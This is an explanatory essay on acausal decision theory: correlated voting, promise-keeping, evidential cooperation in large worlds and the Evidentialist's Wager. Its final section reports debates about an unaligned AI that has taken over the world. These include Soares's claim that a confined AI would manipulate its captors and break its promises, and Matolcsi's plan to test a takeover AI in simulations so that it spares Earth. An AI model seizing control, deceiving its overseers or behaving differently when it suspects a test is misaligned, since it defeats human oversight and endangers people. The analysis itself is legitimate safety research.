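Her opponents can use the same argument. If her voting is equally good evidence of 1,000 extra votes for the other side, the two groups cancel out and her chance of changing the result is back to one in ten million. If the thousand consists of 600 supporters and 400 opponents, the net gain is 200 votes, and the chance is about one in 50,000. If it consists of 400 supporters and 600 opponents, her decision to vote is evidence of a net loss of 200 votes for her side. Kollin acknowledges this possibility, noting that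 a person may be more correlated with the other party's voters than with her own party's.

Whether a voter's decision to vote suggests a net gain for her party depends on why she was hesitating. Rain discourages both parties' supporters, so deciding to go out in it is evidence about turnout on both sides. Boredom with her own candidate is more likely to be limited to her side, so overcoming it is evidence mainly about her own party's turnout. Few voters could estimate this difference in practice, and the correlational case for voting depends entirely on it. Supporters of one party all gain from each other's votes because they want the same result, but supporters of opposing parties do not.

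*The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* considers correlated voters who are much further away. It argues that if the universe is infinite, it contains people effectively identical to the essay's author, who vote as the author does. These copies share the author's politics, so correlated votes from opponents are no longer a problem. But none of the copies votes in the author's election, so they do not make the author's vote any more likely to decide it. Only a voter who cares about the results of elections on distant planets has a stronger reason to vote because of these copies.

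### When you already know your motives

The calculation so far assumes that your vote is evidence about other people. The screening-off objection is that knowing your motives may already give you all of that evidence. One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, the second gives you no further information about a given question.

The political scientist Robert Grafstein argued in 1991 that correlation makes voting rational under evidential decision theory (EDT), but one of his examples shows a difficulty with this argument. He wants to find a colleague who is somewhere between home and the office, so he takes the path he likes best, which works because they have similar tastes. If he took a path he disliked, he would have no reason to expect his colleague there. His evidence about the colleague's path comes from his own taste, and walking down a path adds nothing to it.

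Suppose that either 70 or 50 per cent of your party's supporters feel like voting in an election. You think the two equally likely, and you assume that people do what they feel like doing. If you feel like voting, you should forecast a turnout of 61.7 per cent, and if you don't, 57.5 per cent. Among 50 million supporters, the difference is about two million votes. Your choice would be strong evidence about turnout if you didn't already know how you felt. Since you learn that before you choose, your forecast should still be 61.7 per cent if you feel like voting and stay at home anyway, so the two million votes are not a reason to go.

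Grafstein accepted that a person can act out of character and break the statistical link, but he argued that she cannot rationally expect to do so, because nobody becomes a different type of person just by willing it. This preserves the link but leaves her with little to decide, because if her type settles what she does, deliberating only shows her which type she is.

By election day, a voter has usually also seen how many people like her turned out before, which weakens the evidence further. According to the Alignment Forum article, voting therefore probably has a much lower value under EDT than under logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory (FDT). A follower of FDT avoids this problem, but she still has to work out who shares her decision procedure.

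Ahmed replies that people may share the process of deliberation itself. If so, some of the correlation remains, but only among people who deliberate about voting and act on the result, and many voters may never do that. One reader of *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, a LessWrong post by the AI researcher Adam Jermyn, estimated that people who justify voting by any formal reasoning are at best "a rounding error" in the population.

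A later reply to Jermyn describes a reader in New Zealand who thought that the group could sometimes be much larger. The reader was considering voting for TOP, a small party that had failed to enter parliament at the previous election, and guessed that more than 30 per cent of its potential voters were reasoning in the same way. Because the number of such people had probably not grown, the reader expected TOP to do somewhat worse than before and decided not to vote for it. TOP got about half its previous vote, which fits the forecast, but the same thing would have happened if voters had simply given up on a losing party. The case does show that the argument can be a reason not to vote, because if the whole group would fall short even by voting together, its members may as well do something else.

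### The voter's illusion

Some people seem to treat their own vote as a favorable sign of how others will vote. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it.

In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the forearm back in the water. Before the second attempt, some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told that such people tolerate it worse. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, reports the cover story that there are two types of heart, one healthier than the other. The undergraduates' tolerance changed in whichever direction they had been told was a sign of long life, although keeping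 an arm in cold water can't change a person's type of heart.

In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates imagined supporting Party A in an election in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and another 4 million independents. Some students read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win. A single vote had the same causal effect in both versions. Students who read the second version were more likely to say they would vote and, according to Wikisum, to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A.

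This design accounts for opposing voters. If both parties turn out at equal rates, your voting is a sign that the other side is voting too, and the two effects cancel, but if one party can out-mobilise the other, your voting is a sign that your party will do so. The students' answers therefore shifted in the direction EDT would suggest, at least if screening-off is set aside.

Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. It was an illusion if the students believed that they were bringing other people to the polls, but a follower of EDT can count her vote as good news without believing that. The experiment is evidence about how people reason and can't settle whether they should reason that way. One criticism, made on Wikisum, is that people may not act in a real election as they say they would on a hypothetical questionnaire. The students may also have simply felt that their party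 needed them more in the second version.

The cold-water result is a reason to be wary of this habit of mind. As with the smoking lesion, neither CDT nor FDT recommends acting to produce a good sign. Even under EDT, a student who knows that she is holding out to get a good result can no longer treat that result as a sign of good health. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), by Eldar Shafir and Tversky, uses the term "quasi-magical thinking" for cases where people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing that they can, and applies it to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

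### Promises and secrets

The correlational argument for voting works even if voters don't predict one another, but someone who accepts your promise is trying to predict you, so recognition matters much more for promises. Keeping promises is a puzzle for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Hoffman observes in *Taking integrity literally* that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to imply that you should trick people for the greater good.

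In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that he chooses the option whose consequences he likes best. But when he imagines choosing an option, he pretends that choosing it causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he therefore counts the disadvantages of the other person having known beforehand that he would break it.

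Suppose a friend has told you a secret. Hearing it was worth 50 units to you, and passing it on would gain you another 20. An ordinary calculation favors passing it on, since you already have the 50. Christiano instead asks what would have happened if your friend had known you would pass it on. She would have kept the secret to herself, so by his reasoning you gain 20 and lose 50 by passing it on, and you stay silent. Christiano admits that this is strange, because the loss lies in the past and your friend has already told you. He makes the decision as if he did not yet know whether she would. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes requires the same follow-through.

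*Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano 2013) presents an earlier, more abstract version, in which the right act is the one that would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. A friend who knew that your theory recommended betrayal would never have confided in you, so the theory recommends being trustworthy. This works only if your friend knows which theory you follow. In the 2016 version, she only needs some way to judge what you are like.

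Christiano lists several ways the other person might form her opinion of you. She may draw on your past behaviour, her experience with similar people, your reputation, and how you come across in conversation. She may also reason about what you are likely to do. Christiano argues that these influences together must account for all of her opinion, and that each gives you some reason to behave with integrity. Pretending that your decision directly determines her opinion should therefore lead to roughly the right choice.

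That step doesn't follow, because the influences may explain all of her opinion without all of it depending on your decision. If she trusts you mainly because people like you have treated her well, and your choice is only slight evidence about theirs, then most of her trust would have been there anyway. In the example of the secret, you still do better by passing it on if the link between your decision and her trust is weaker than 40 per cent. Christiano says the strength of each influence varies widely, and that some count only because he uses updateless decision theory, the policy-based theory that Wei Dai proposed. Several others, such as reputation, are ordinary causes.

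Christiano also argues that a small chance of being caught is a poor excuse for treating someone badly. Suppose Alice has either a 50 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of noticing that Bob has treated her badly. Christiano expects her to react about ten times as strongly if she notices in the second case, because she needs a larger penalty to deter him, she has fewer such cases to learn from, and people think that someone who cheats when he is unlikely to be caught has shown his real character. If Bob loses 10 units when caught in the first case and 100 in the second, his expected loss is 5 either way. This reason to behave well disappears only if nobody could ever find out or guess. Someone who rejects acausal reasoning entirely can accept this argument.

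Christiano recommends conduct close to ordinary decency. He aims to be someone whom others will predictably be glad to have dealt with, and he refuses to use complicated reasoning to explain why harming someone is consistent with integrity. He treats keeping his word as one consideration among others, and he would probably lie if declining to answer would itself reveal what he wants to hide. He is also wary of taking the pretence too literally. If he and another person had to think of the same number from 1 to 20, he would not assume that choosing 17 made the other person choose it too.

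Christiano made an exception to this restraint for retaliation. In 2016 he was willing to harm someone who had wronged him expecting no consequences, even if doing so brought him no direct benefit. Six years later he still broadly endorsed the argument but was more hesitant to retaliate. The reasoning that supports keeping a promise at a loss can also support punishing people at a loss, or refusing to give in to a threat.

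### Reputation, habit and extra taxes

In *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, Jermyn argues that people coordinate acausally when they vote, recycle, stick to a diet or act honourably. In each case, he thinks, a person sees that her choice is linked to the choices of others who think as she does, and picks what would be best if they all picked it. He used to think of acausal coordination as something strange that future AI systems might do.

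Several readers offered simpler explanations. One thought people vote for social and emotional reasons, and that "if everyone thought like that" is a rationalisation. Another pointed out that turnout figures are public, so voting today can influence future voters in the ordinary way. Jermyn answered that one vote hardly changes the signal from those figures, and that he had no idea how much his town recycled. This is a fair reply to the point about signals, but it doesn't address habit. A third reader compared most voters to rocks with "Vote" painted on them, and non-voters to rocks with a different label. On this view, most voters vote because they are voters. Others thought people vote because they want to be virtuous.

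Dieting is Jermyn's best case for close similarity, since you will be more like yourself tomorrow than like almost anyone else. He quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who set a limit for each kind of meal and kept to it by reminding himself that he would make the same decision next time. A reader reported success with the same method after studying Carlsmith's work, so such explicit reasoning can apparently change what someone does. But today's choice also affects tomorrow's through memory and habit, and a follower of CDT could keep to the diet for that reason.

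Voluntary extra taxes are a better test because people aren't in the habit of paying them. Many people want higher taxes, including on themselves, yet almost nobody volunteers to pay more. Jermyn suggests that since hardly anyone pays extra, a person who considers it has no large group of likely payers to be correlated with. A critic preferred the simpler explanation that voting is normal and paying extra taxes isn't. Another reader pointed out that voting gives people like you more power over decisions, whereas extra tax goes into the same budget as everybody else's.

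Jermyn's explanation fits the facts, but it implies that people join in only where many others already do, and habit and social pressure would produce the same pattern. A follower of FDT who wanted higher taxes would instead consider what would happen if everyone who reasoned as she did paid more, but almost nobody seems to act on that reasoning.

Jermyn liked one reader's distinction between doing what an acausal decision theory recommends and going through the reasoning. Most honest people and regular voters probably do only the first. They may act as superrational agents would, but habit and reputation are enough to explain their behavior, so it is little evidence that the reasoning would be reliable in an unfamiliar case where neither offers guidance.

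## Cooperating with civilisations that can never be reached

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to serve the values of distant agents who reason as you do, because doing so is evidence that they serve yours. Its proponents think this is a reason to help even a civilisation so distant that no signal will ever pass between it and Earth. Habit and reputation cannot explain such help. Oesterheld gave the first full account of ECL in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), calling it multiverse-wide superrationality.

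Oesterheld does not expect superrationality to matter much on Earth, because people there usually have better evidence about each other than their own decisions provide. Nobody has such evidence about distant civilisations. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) concerns agents who reason alike but want different things. A voter has little to trade with her copies on other planets, because they share her politics.

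### The argument and its premises

Oesterheld starts from a variant of Hofstadter's twenty-player game. Anyone who answers C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who answers D gives herself $5. If everyone answers C, each gets $38, and if everyone answers D, each gets $5. This time the organiser tells the players that he chose them because they think alike about odd problems of this kind. Oesterheld would cooperate, and he argues that agents scattered across a vast universe are in much the same position:

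1. The universe is so large that it contains many civilisations ours can never affect.
2. Some agents there think about this sort of choice as you do, so your decision is evidence about theirs.
3. Some of those agents have values that differ from yours.
4. They care about what happens in your part of the universe, and you care about what happens in theirs.
5. Each side can work out roughly what the other values, and can sometimes provide it at little cost to itself.
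6. Therefore your decision to help them is evidence that they help you, and everyone involved can expect to gain.

Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left where you live. You can reduce it by one more unit, or you can build a happy, inventive society that agents elsewhere would value at 100 units. Far away, someone who cares only about art and interesting things lives in a world full of both, but also full of suffering that she could easily relieve. If she thinks as you do, your choice to build the society is evidence that she will choose to relieve the suffering in her world.

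The first premise is fairly safe, since space may well be infinite and some interpretations of quantum mechanics add further branches of reality. The third is less obvious, because it requires agents who make decisions in the same way but want different things. Oesterheld argues that decision-making and goals can vary independently, since a decision theory is a method for pursuing goals and does not select them. Twenty pure sadists who played his game for hours of torture instead of dollars would also do best by cooperating, if they reasoned alike. He adds that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, both take non-causal reasoning seriously but have very different values. These examples show that agents who reason similarly can have different values, but not how common this is.

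The case for cooperating with civilisations that can never be reached depends on caring about distant outcomes. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, assumes that people have what he calls universe-wide values. For someone with such values, a large enough impact on places beyond our reach would dominate her assessment of what to do. Oesterheld admits that most people seem to care more about what is near, and that agents with purely local concerns cannot benefit from anything done elsewhere.

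The fifth premise requires some knowledge of alien values. Yudkowsky has argued that small errors about values can be disastrous, because a mind with nearly every human value but no dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Oesterheld replies that people often help each other without being able to describe even their own values in detail. He hopes that evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution can support educated guesses about what evolved creatures tend to want.

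Superrational cooperation does not require anyone to predict you or check whether you kept your side of a bargain. The agents you help do not even need to be able to help you. Suppose A can help only B, B only C, and C only A. If all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C helps A.

### What it asks of a person

Under the full form of ECL, each participant acts in their own corner of the universe to maximise the same weighted sum of all participants' values, rather than only their own values. Oesterheld argues that you should give your own values no special priority in this sum, because if you favour yours, the others will presumably favour theirs, and all of you will miss some of the gains from trade.

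Since nobody knows what that sum contains, his practical advice is much milder. He recommends promoting cooperation on Earth, moral reflection and tolerance of many values. He also wants to make sure that our descendants, including advanced AI systems, reason well about decision theory, because they will be better placed to work out whom to help and how. Campaigning for your own narrow values becomes less attractive, because it is evidence that agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

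Pretending to cooperate is useless under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In ordinary dealings, you can sometimes get the benefits of generosity just by looking generous. But under ECL, if you talk about cooperation and do little about it, that is evidence that your distant counterparts are doing the same.

Many people would support moral reflection and tolerance without having heard of ECL. ECL is distinctive because it can require you to sacrifice something you value to produce something you may not care about at all.

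### When the sacrifice pays

Whether such a sacrifice makes sense depends on how many agents your decision is evidence about and what they want. Imagine there are two types of agent, with n of each besides you. Every agent can either make 1 unit of what its own type values or cooperate by making 3 units of what the other type values. Let d be the rise in the share of the other type who cooperate, given that you do, and s the same rise among your own type.

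If you cooperate, you give up 1 unit, and you should expect sn more agents of your own type to give up a unit each. You should also expect dn more agents of the other type to make 3 units each of what you value. Cooperation therefore pays if

3dn > 1 + sn

Suppose that d and s are both one percentage point. With ten agents of each type, you would expect to gain 0.3 units and lose 1.1, so you should not cooperate. With a thousand of each, you would expect to gain 30 and lose 11. The break-even point is fifty. As n grows, the one unit that you personally give up soon becomes negligible, and the condition is roughly

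3d > s

So the links can be extremely weak. If d and s are both one in a million and there are a billion agents of each type, you would still expect to gain 3,000 units and lose 1,001. Oesterheld makes the same point with a case where your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, so you can expect ten million more cooperators. In his view, the argument holds even if 99.99 per cent of all agents ignore the idea.

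In a two-person game, a weak link supports cooperation only when the stakes are very lopsided. In a large world, having many agents can make up for weak links, but no number of agents helps if s is more than three times d.

Oesterheld's simplest calculation leaves out this problem by assuming that all the agents are perfectly correlated, so d and s are both 1. He concludes that you should help others whenever you can do more for them than for yourself. That follows from the assumption, but how closely the agents are correlated is the most doubtful question.

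### Bargaining with nobody at the table

Real agents would not divide into two equal types with matching trade-offs, and they would have to settle on terms of cooperation without communicating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem.

In his introductory example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and they live in different universes. Alice gets one unit of value from each unit of resource that either of them spends on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns within each universe, so spending x units on them in either one produces √(2x) units of value. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. But Bob gains little from the last few units he spends at home, and he would gain a lot from the first few that Alice spent on his values. If Alice spends 2 on Bob's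 values and Bob spends 3 on hers, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4.

Other deals also leave both better off. If they divide their resources as efficiently as possible, Alice can get as much as 12.5 without making Bob worse off than he was alone, and Bob can get about 4.47 without making Alice worse off. Treutlein considers the Nash bargaining solution a plausible choice. It picks the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Here each would put about 1.85 towards Bob's values, leaving Alice with about 11.3 and Bob with about 3.84. Since the rule follows from a few simple axioms, Treutlein hopes it might stand out to agents who cannot confer.

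Alice and Bob know everything about each other, whereas we know almost nothing about distant civilisations. Treutlein therefore gives each agent a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. An agent knows its own type and has only beliefs about how common the other types are. In a large enough world, a deal is good for an agent if

(belief in other types) × (gain from each) > (belief in own type) × (loss from each)

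summed over all the other types. If you think that half of all agents share your values, the deal with a ratio of 3 to 1 is attractive, because 3 × 0.5 exceeds 1 × 0.5. If you think that 80 per cent do, it isn't, because 3 × 0.2 is less than 0.8. If you are certain that everyone shares your values, there is nobody to trade with. In one of Treutlein's models, where spending has square-root returns, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the belief in the other type. They fall more slowly if returns diminish faster.

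Treutlein has to assume that the number of agents is finite, that each agent can commit itself once and for all, and that each agent values the whole as the sum of the value it places on what happens in each universe. The last assumption excludes agents who care about average happiness across all universes.

Treutlein also needs a replacement for the usual idea of equilibrium, in which players hold each other's choices fixed and so never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which no player expects to do better by choosing differently, given what she would learn about the others from her choice. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as an ordinary equilibrium also qualifies. In the proof, he constructs beliefs under which anyone who departs from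 the deal learns that the others are not cooperating either. This shows that such beliefs are consistent, but not that anyone has evidence for them.

Another problem is that some members of a group may do better by leaving the general deal and making a smaller one among themselves. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution doesn't always prevent this. People might settle this by talking, but agents who can't communicate would each have to guess which deal the others had in mind.

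### Similar reasoning and similar values

Treutlein's model gives less weight to any type that contains many agents who do not reason superrationally. He notes that an agent might think those who share its values are likely to cooperate along with it, but doubt that others are. Suppose half of all agents share your values, and 10 per cent of that half reason as you do, but only 2 per cent of the other half do. The 3-to-1 deal is now a bad one, because 3 × 0.02 is less than 0.10.

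DiGiovanni (2025) bases an objection on this possibility in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, so in the earlier example s may be much larger than d. If s is more than three times d, a follower of EDT who accepts everything else in Oesterheld's argument should go on serving her own values. He thinks this is a reason to doubt that ECL can guide humans or early AI systems, and probably advanced ones too.

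*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler, 2025) gives a reason to expect such a gap. Buhler argues that two agents whose decisions match closely probably have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are probably related. A common origin would usually give them similar values too. For example, most people would bet that Alice's decisions after lunch match those of Alice before lunch, who wants the same things, more closely than those of a random superrational agent elsewhere in the universe. Buhler wrote the piece in 2023, no longer stands by all of it, and considers DiGiovanni's version better.

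Buhler adds that these links are fragile. To match you, another agent must share your decision theory, process evidence as you do, and have seen similar evidence. Even the two Alices could reach different conclusions because of a change in mood. But in a large world, the case for ECL depends only on the ratio of s to d, so it is unaffected if moods and accidents weaken both links equally. A source of similarity that works mainly among agents with the same values does weaken it.

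Near-copies are such a source. Suppose that near-copies, who share your values, always choose as you do, and that your cooperation makes everyone else, whether or not they share your values, 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate. In a large world, the 3-to-1 deal is then worthwhile only if near-copies make up less than about one in 500 of those who share your values. Oesterheld answered the objection that we correlate only with near-copies by arguing that a given decision theory is compatible with a huge range of minds and goals. That is a good reason to think d is above zero, but not that it is more than a third of s.

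Supporters of ECL have a better reply, which describes the choice more abstractly. In their description, you are deciding whether to commit yourself to benefiting the combined values of everyone who engages in ECL, rather than whether to build an art gallery or relieve some particular suffering. They think many different agents would naturally think of this option and would face it in much the same position, whatever their values. They also expect successful reasoners to converge on similar methods. If they are right, d could be close to s, and cooperation would be worthwhile.

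Such a commitment is only an intention until it requires a sacrifice. By then you will know the details of your situation, and your choice will be evidence mainly about agents who face something similar. Critics doubt that keeping the commitment at that point affects what it was rational to expect when you made it. Oesterheld would answer that you should act as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act before you learned the details. ECL therefore also depends on agents keeping their commitments, even though nobody observes whether they do.

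Nobody has a method for measuring d or s, and even supporters of ECL consider the ratio unsettled. The practical case for ECL is therefore weak for now, because a plausible change in one unmeasured number would reverse the advice.

### Effects that could point either way

A further objection is that we cannot tell whether the distant effects are good or bad overall. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for situations in which an act has huge, unforeseeable effects and you have no grounds for thinking they are more likely to be good than bad.

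One critic gives a numerical example in which you think there is a 10 per cent chance that your choice has acausal influence. If it does, its expected value could be anywhere from −5 × 10^50 to 10^51, and you cannot narrow the range. If it doesn't, its expected value is 10^20. Overall, the expected value lies somewhere between about −5 × 10^49 and 10^50. The 10^20 is too small to make a noticeable difference to that range, so you can no longer say whether the act is worth doing.

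Supporters reply that everyone faces this problem. If your decisions are linked to events across the universe, they are linked whether or not you think about ECL, so someone who ignores it and improves the lives of farm animals has the same problem. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that ignoring ECL is the safe choice, but it doesn't give a reason to follow ECL. If we don't know whether the distant effects are good or bad, they favour neither course.

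Oesterheld gives some reasons to think that the links between agents' decisions are mostly positive. If you learned that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others do. And while the members of a group can all act alike, they can't all do the opposite of one another, because if B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then C always does the same as A. It is therefore reasonable to expect agents to cooperate when others do, but this leaves open who cooperates, with whom, and whether what they produce is what you value.

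### The Evidentialist's Wager

So far the argument has assumed EDT or something close to it. A follower of CDT can ignore agents she cannot affect. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2021) argues that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected you to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Under EDT, taking only box B has an expected value of 9.9 lives and taking both has an expected value of 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by exactly one life.

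Now suppose you give EDT a 1 per cent chance of being right and CDT 99 per cent. Weighted by those chances, the argument for one box is worth 0.088 lives and the argument for two is worth 0.99, so you take both. You would take one box if EDT's stakes were more than 11.25 times as large. They would be if more than 1,025 distant agents faced the same problem and your taking one box made each of them 1 percentage point more likely to do the same. CDT's stakes stay at one life however many agents there are, because you don't cause anything they do.

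This requires you to weigh decision theories by their stakes as well as by how likely you think they are to be right. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In the first, a million lives depend on your choice according to EDT, but only a stick of gum does according to CDT. In the second, the stakes are reversed. Many people would take one box in the first case and two in the second, although each theory recommends the same choice in both. They also imagine a book that conclusively proves which decision theory is right and costs $5. If lives are at stake, it seems reckless not to buy it, yet the $5 is wasted according to either theory taken alone.

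They acknowledge a serious gap. If you are unsure which decision theory is right, you should presumably also be unsure how to weigh decision theories against one another, then how to settle that question, and so on without end. They assume this regress has a solution but do not provide one.

The stakes are not always larger under EDT. They are half as large if the only agent correlated with you is an evil twin who undoes half the good you do. MacAskill and colleagues consider such cases rare, because anyone correlated with one agent is probably correlated with a great many. If most of those agents tended to do the opposite of you, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and its stakes would again be enormous. The Wager therefore makes EDT's verdict more important whether that verdict is to take one box or both.

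For the same reason, it can't rescue ECL from DiGiovanni's objection. In the example with two types, let c be your credence in EDT. Weighing the theories by their stakes favours cooperation if

c × (3d − s) × n > 1

With d and s at one percentage point and a 1 per cent credence in EDT, you should cooperate if there are more than 5,000 agents of each type. But if s is more than three times d, the left-hand side is negative. Under both EDT and CDT, you should then serve your own values, and adding more agents only strengthens EDT's case against cooperating.

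### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Both ECL and the Wager multiply a small quantity by a vast one, which is often a sign that an argument has gone wrong. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward you. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, yet few people think you should do it.

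Oesterheld answers that ECL differs from staking everything on one unlikely event because its small probabilities concern separate agents. If a box holds a million balls, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly holds many blue balls. Similarly, if your cooperation makes each of a billion agents slightly more likely to cooperate, and their decisions are otherwise mostly independent, a large number will almost certainly do so.

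This works for uncertainty about individual agents, but not for doubts that apply to all of them at once. If EDT is wrong, on CDT's account your sacrifice achieved nothing, however many distant agents there were. Someone who cooperates because of a 1 per cent credence in EDT is 99 per cent sure that she has given something up for no good reason. The same problem arises for someone who cooperates because of a small chance that d is large enough.

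A 1 per cent chance is probably not too small to act on, since people buy insurance against less likely disasters. But the credence that the Wager needs shrinks as the number of agents grows. MacAskill and colleagues mention an estimate that Earth could sustain 10^16 future human lives of normal length. With that many agents of each type, and d and s again at one percentage point, a credence in EDT of about five in a quadrillion would be enough. In an infinite universe, they find that any credence above zero is enough on one leading way of comparing infinite outcomes. Awkwardly, that method can rank two worlds differently merely because the same people, equally well off, are in different places.

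At that point the Wager looks much more like the mugging. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a certainty if the stakes are high enough. It implies that we should accept the near-certain destruction of all life on Earth for a one in 10^100 chance of a sufficiently wonderful future. But fanaticism is hard to reject altogether, because rules that always avoid it tend to produce circular preferences. Still, someone who is nearly certain of CDT can reasonably refuse to let a very small doubt decide everything she does. Supporters of ECL largely agree, but argue that nobody should be that certain of CDT while the experts disagree. For someone who gives EDT a substantial chance, the main difficulty is then the relative size of d and s, rather than tiny probabilities.

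Research on ECL has continued on a small scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent vast amounts of suffering, did some of the early work together with its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. According to CLR's *Overview*, ECL is not currently one of CLR's research priorities. LessWrong's index page *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* lists new posts from March and April 2026, including a proposal that each universe should specialise in the goods where it has the greatest comparative advantage.

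## Bargaining in advance with a future AI

The civilisations in ECL have no quarrel with humanity. Some LessWrong writers have asked whether a similar bargain could protect people from a more dangerous partner, an AI that has seized control of the world and does not share human values. Such an AI would probably kill people as a side effect of using the planet for something else. The usual example is an AI that wants only to make as many paper clips as possible. The hope is that it would spare Earth in return for some benefit from a place it can never reach.

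### Why cooperative agents need not be kind

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares argues against the recurring suggestion that an AI following FDT would leave humanity a few stars because such agents cooperate. He imagines Omicron, who offers the two boxes from Newcomb's problem but decides whether to fill the first one without predicting what anyone will choose. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because Omicron's decision doesn't depend on the agent's choice. For the same reason, the agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

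People who want better treatment than the rock must make the AI's gains depend on how it treats them. Suppose they have the AI locked up and offer to release it in return for half the universe. After studying it, they put the chance that it will keep the deal at 50 per cent. They release it because a quarter of the universe on average is better than they would get from the next AI. But by the same reasoning they would also have released an AI that was going to cheat, and it would have ended up with twice as many paper clips. The offer gives the AI a reason to keep the deal only if they would have kept a cheating AI locked up.

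Soares thinks the AI would manipulate its captors. Even if it couldn't, he argues, anyone able to read its mind well enough to make the deal could probably build a trustworthy AI instead. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, adds that nobody could punish such an AI for breaking its word.

This is a good argument against any bargain that today's humans would have to check themselves, but it doesn't rule out one that somebody far more capable would check.

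### Payment from the worlds where humans keep control

David Matolcsi proposes such a bargain in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), and traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. Suppose some civilisations like ours solve the alignment problem, by getting advanced AI to pursue what people want, and go on to control much of the universe. They could simulate societies on the verge of building AI, realistically enough that a newly powerful AI could not tell the simulation from reality.

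When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulation's makers watch what it does. It passes the test if it prevents anyone from building dangerous rivals, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the makers reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

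An AI that takes over the real world faces the same choice without knowing whether its world is real or a test. A paper-clip maximiser that spares people loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is a test. By this simple calculation, it should spare them if it thinks the chance of a test is greater than one in eleven.

Matolcsi's plan answers Soares's objection about dependence, because the humans who reward the AI have superintelligent help and can see what it does before they reward it. The plan also avoids a problem with a scheme Soares rejected in 2022, in which humans would reward the AI out of the half of the universe it had given them. Under that scheme, the AI would get 51 per cent of the universe by agreeing and all of it by refusing. In Matolcsi's plan, the reward comes from worlds the AI never controlled, and he asks only for Earth in return.

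In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares objected that the simulations add nothing to the bargain. Suppose humans keep control in one world in a billion and run a trillion simulated copies there. An AI that counts copies would think it a thousand times likelier to be in a test than in reality. But an AI that cares how much of reality becomes paper clips should compare total resources, and these humans have only about a billionth as much as the AI-run worlds, however many copies they make. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, largely agreed, and thought accurate prediction could replace the simulations. Matolcsi wanted to keep them in case the first AI to take over reasons more like a CDT follower. Such an AI would have a reason to spare people only if it might be in a test, where sparing them could cause the reward.

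### What Earth would cost

Let h be the share of worlds where humans keep control, and f the fraction of their resources that they pledge there. For each AI-run world, the pledge comes on average to

h × f / (1 − h)

of a world's resources. The bargain is worth accepting if this is more than c, the fraction of its resources that the AI would lose by sparing Earth. If h and f are both 1 per cent, each AI-run world is owed about one ten-thousandth of a world's resources.

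The planet itself is a tiny part of c, which comes mainly from delay, because the fastest way to start expanding into space might be to cover Earth with factories and make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Allowing for alien civilisations that might claim territory first, Matolcsi estimates the loss from a year's delay at no more than one hundred-millionth. The pledge of one ten-thousandth is ten thousand times that upper limit.

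Greenblatt assumed a much smaller pledge, in which evolved life controls 1 per cent of all worlds and gives up a millionth of its resources, or about one hundred-millionth of the total. That is just enough to cover Matolcsi's upper figure and is fifty times Ord's. Greenblatt later wrote, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth.

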